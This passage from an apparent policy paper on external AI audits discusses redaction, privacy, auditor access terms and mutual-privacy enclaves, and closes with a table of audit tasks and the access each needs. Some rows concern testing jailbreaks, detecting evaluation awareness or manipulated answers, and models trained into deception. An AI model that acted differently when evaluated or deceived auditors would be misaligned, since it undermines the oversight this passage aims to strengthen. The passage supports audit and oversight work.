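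Cotra's argument is about publication, not what auditors may see. Redacting a report does not reduce an auditor's exposure to training data, because the auditor has already read the material. Worries about publication are also a poor reason to deny access, because a developer can show an auditor a sensitive transcript and still keep it out of the report.

Privacy rarely justifies removing a whole finding. If a model reproduced private letters in three of 1,000 tests, the auditor can publish that rate without quoting the letters. If a training example that taught deception came from a real conversation, the auditor can paraphrase it and leave out the details that identify the user. A developer that cites privacy to block publication of how often a model reproduces private text is probably protecting something else. Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings, since the finding may be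 that a secret training method makes models deceptive.

Contracts can make misuse of these grounds easier to detect. Anthropic's fixed list of categories helps because METR can check a redaction against the list and say publicly if it doesn't fit. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions also helps. Neither company's published terms give the final decision to someone outside the company. An independent referee who could read both the redacted and unredacted versions would be a stronger check, and only one more person would see the data.

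*Position* (2025), a paper on mutual privacy in evaluations, argues that external evaluation works only if it protects both the developer and the auditor. The on-site devices that stop auditors from taking data away can also let the developer watch their work and learn their test questions. An enclave would prevent this, but the developer would lose its logs, so an auditor could reserve a small set of test questions for an enclave and do the rest of the work on logged machines.

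### The least access each task needs

*Structured Access for Third Party Research* sets out which forms of access different kinds of research on models require. The table below lists the access required for the audit tasks discussed so far and the training data that each kind of access exposes. The entries assume that the developer answers questions honestly. An auditor who suspects deception needs to choose which records to open and verify which model is running, and may have to read more. None of these tasks requires the auditor to take away a copy of the weights.

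| Audit task | Least access that is usually enough | Training data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether known jailbreaks work | Black-box | Nothing beyond what customers can obtain, if the usual filters stay on |
| Compare how the model treats two groups | Black-box, with a high query limit | Nothing beyond what customers can obtain, if the usual filters stay on |
| Estimate how often a very rare dangerous answer occurs | Grey-box, with token probabilities | Extraction becomes cheaper, and the auditor can confirm that the model memorized a known passage |
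| Detect manipulated answers or evaluation awareness | Activations on the auditor's own prompts, through a remote interface | Slightly stronger membership inference, and possibly facts that the model would refuse to state |
| Check whether fine-tuning restores dangerous abilities | Remote fine-tuning that returns only scores | Very little, but possibly long memorized passages if the auditor can read the outputs |
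| Find when in training a behavior appeared | Remote queries to a series of checkpoints, without optimizer states | Stronger membership inference, mainly for small fine-tuning datasets |
| Look for patterns in real users' conversations | Probes that the server trains, with only averages released | Very little, if the server also limits the number of results |
| Trace a behavior to its source in training | The auditor's own searches of the data, in a secure room | The full text of every example that the auditor opens |
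| Review the developer's test methods | Documents and test results | Only text that the documents quote |
| Check that the developer follows its own safety rules | Documents, logs and staff interviews | Any user conversations that the logs contain |
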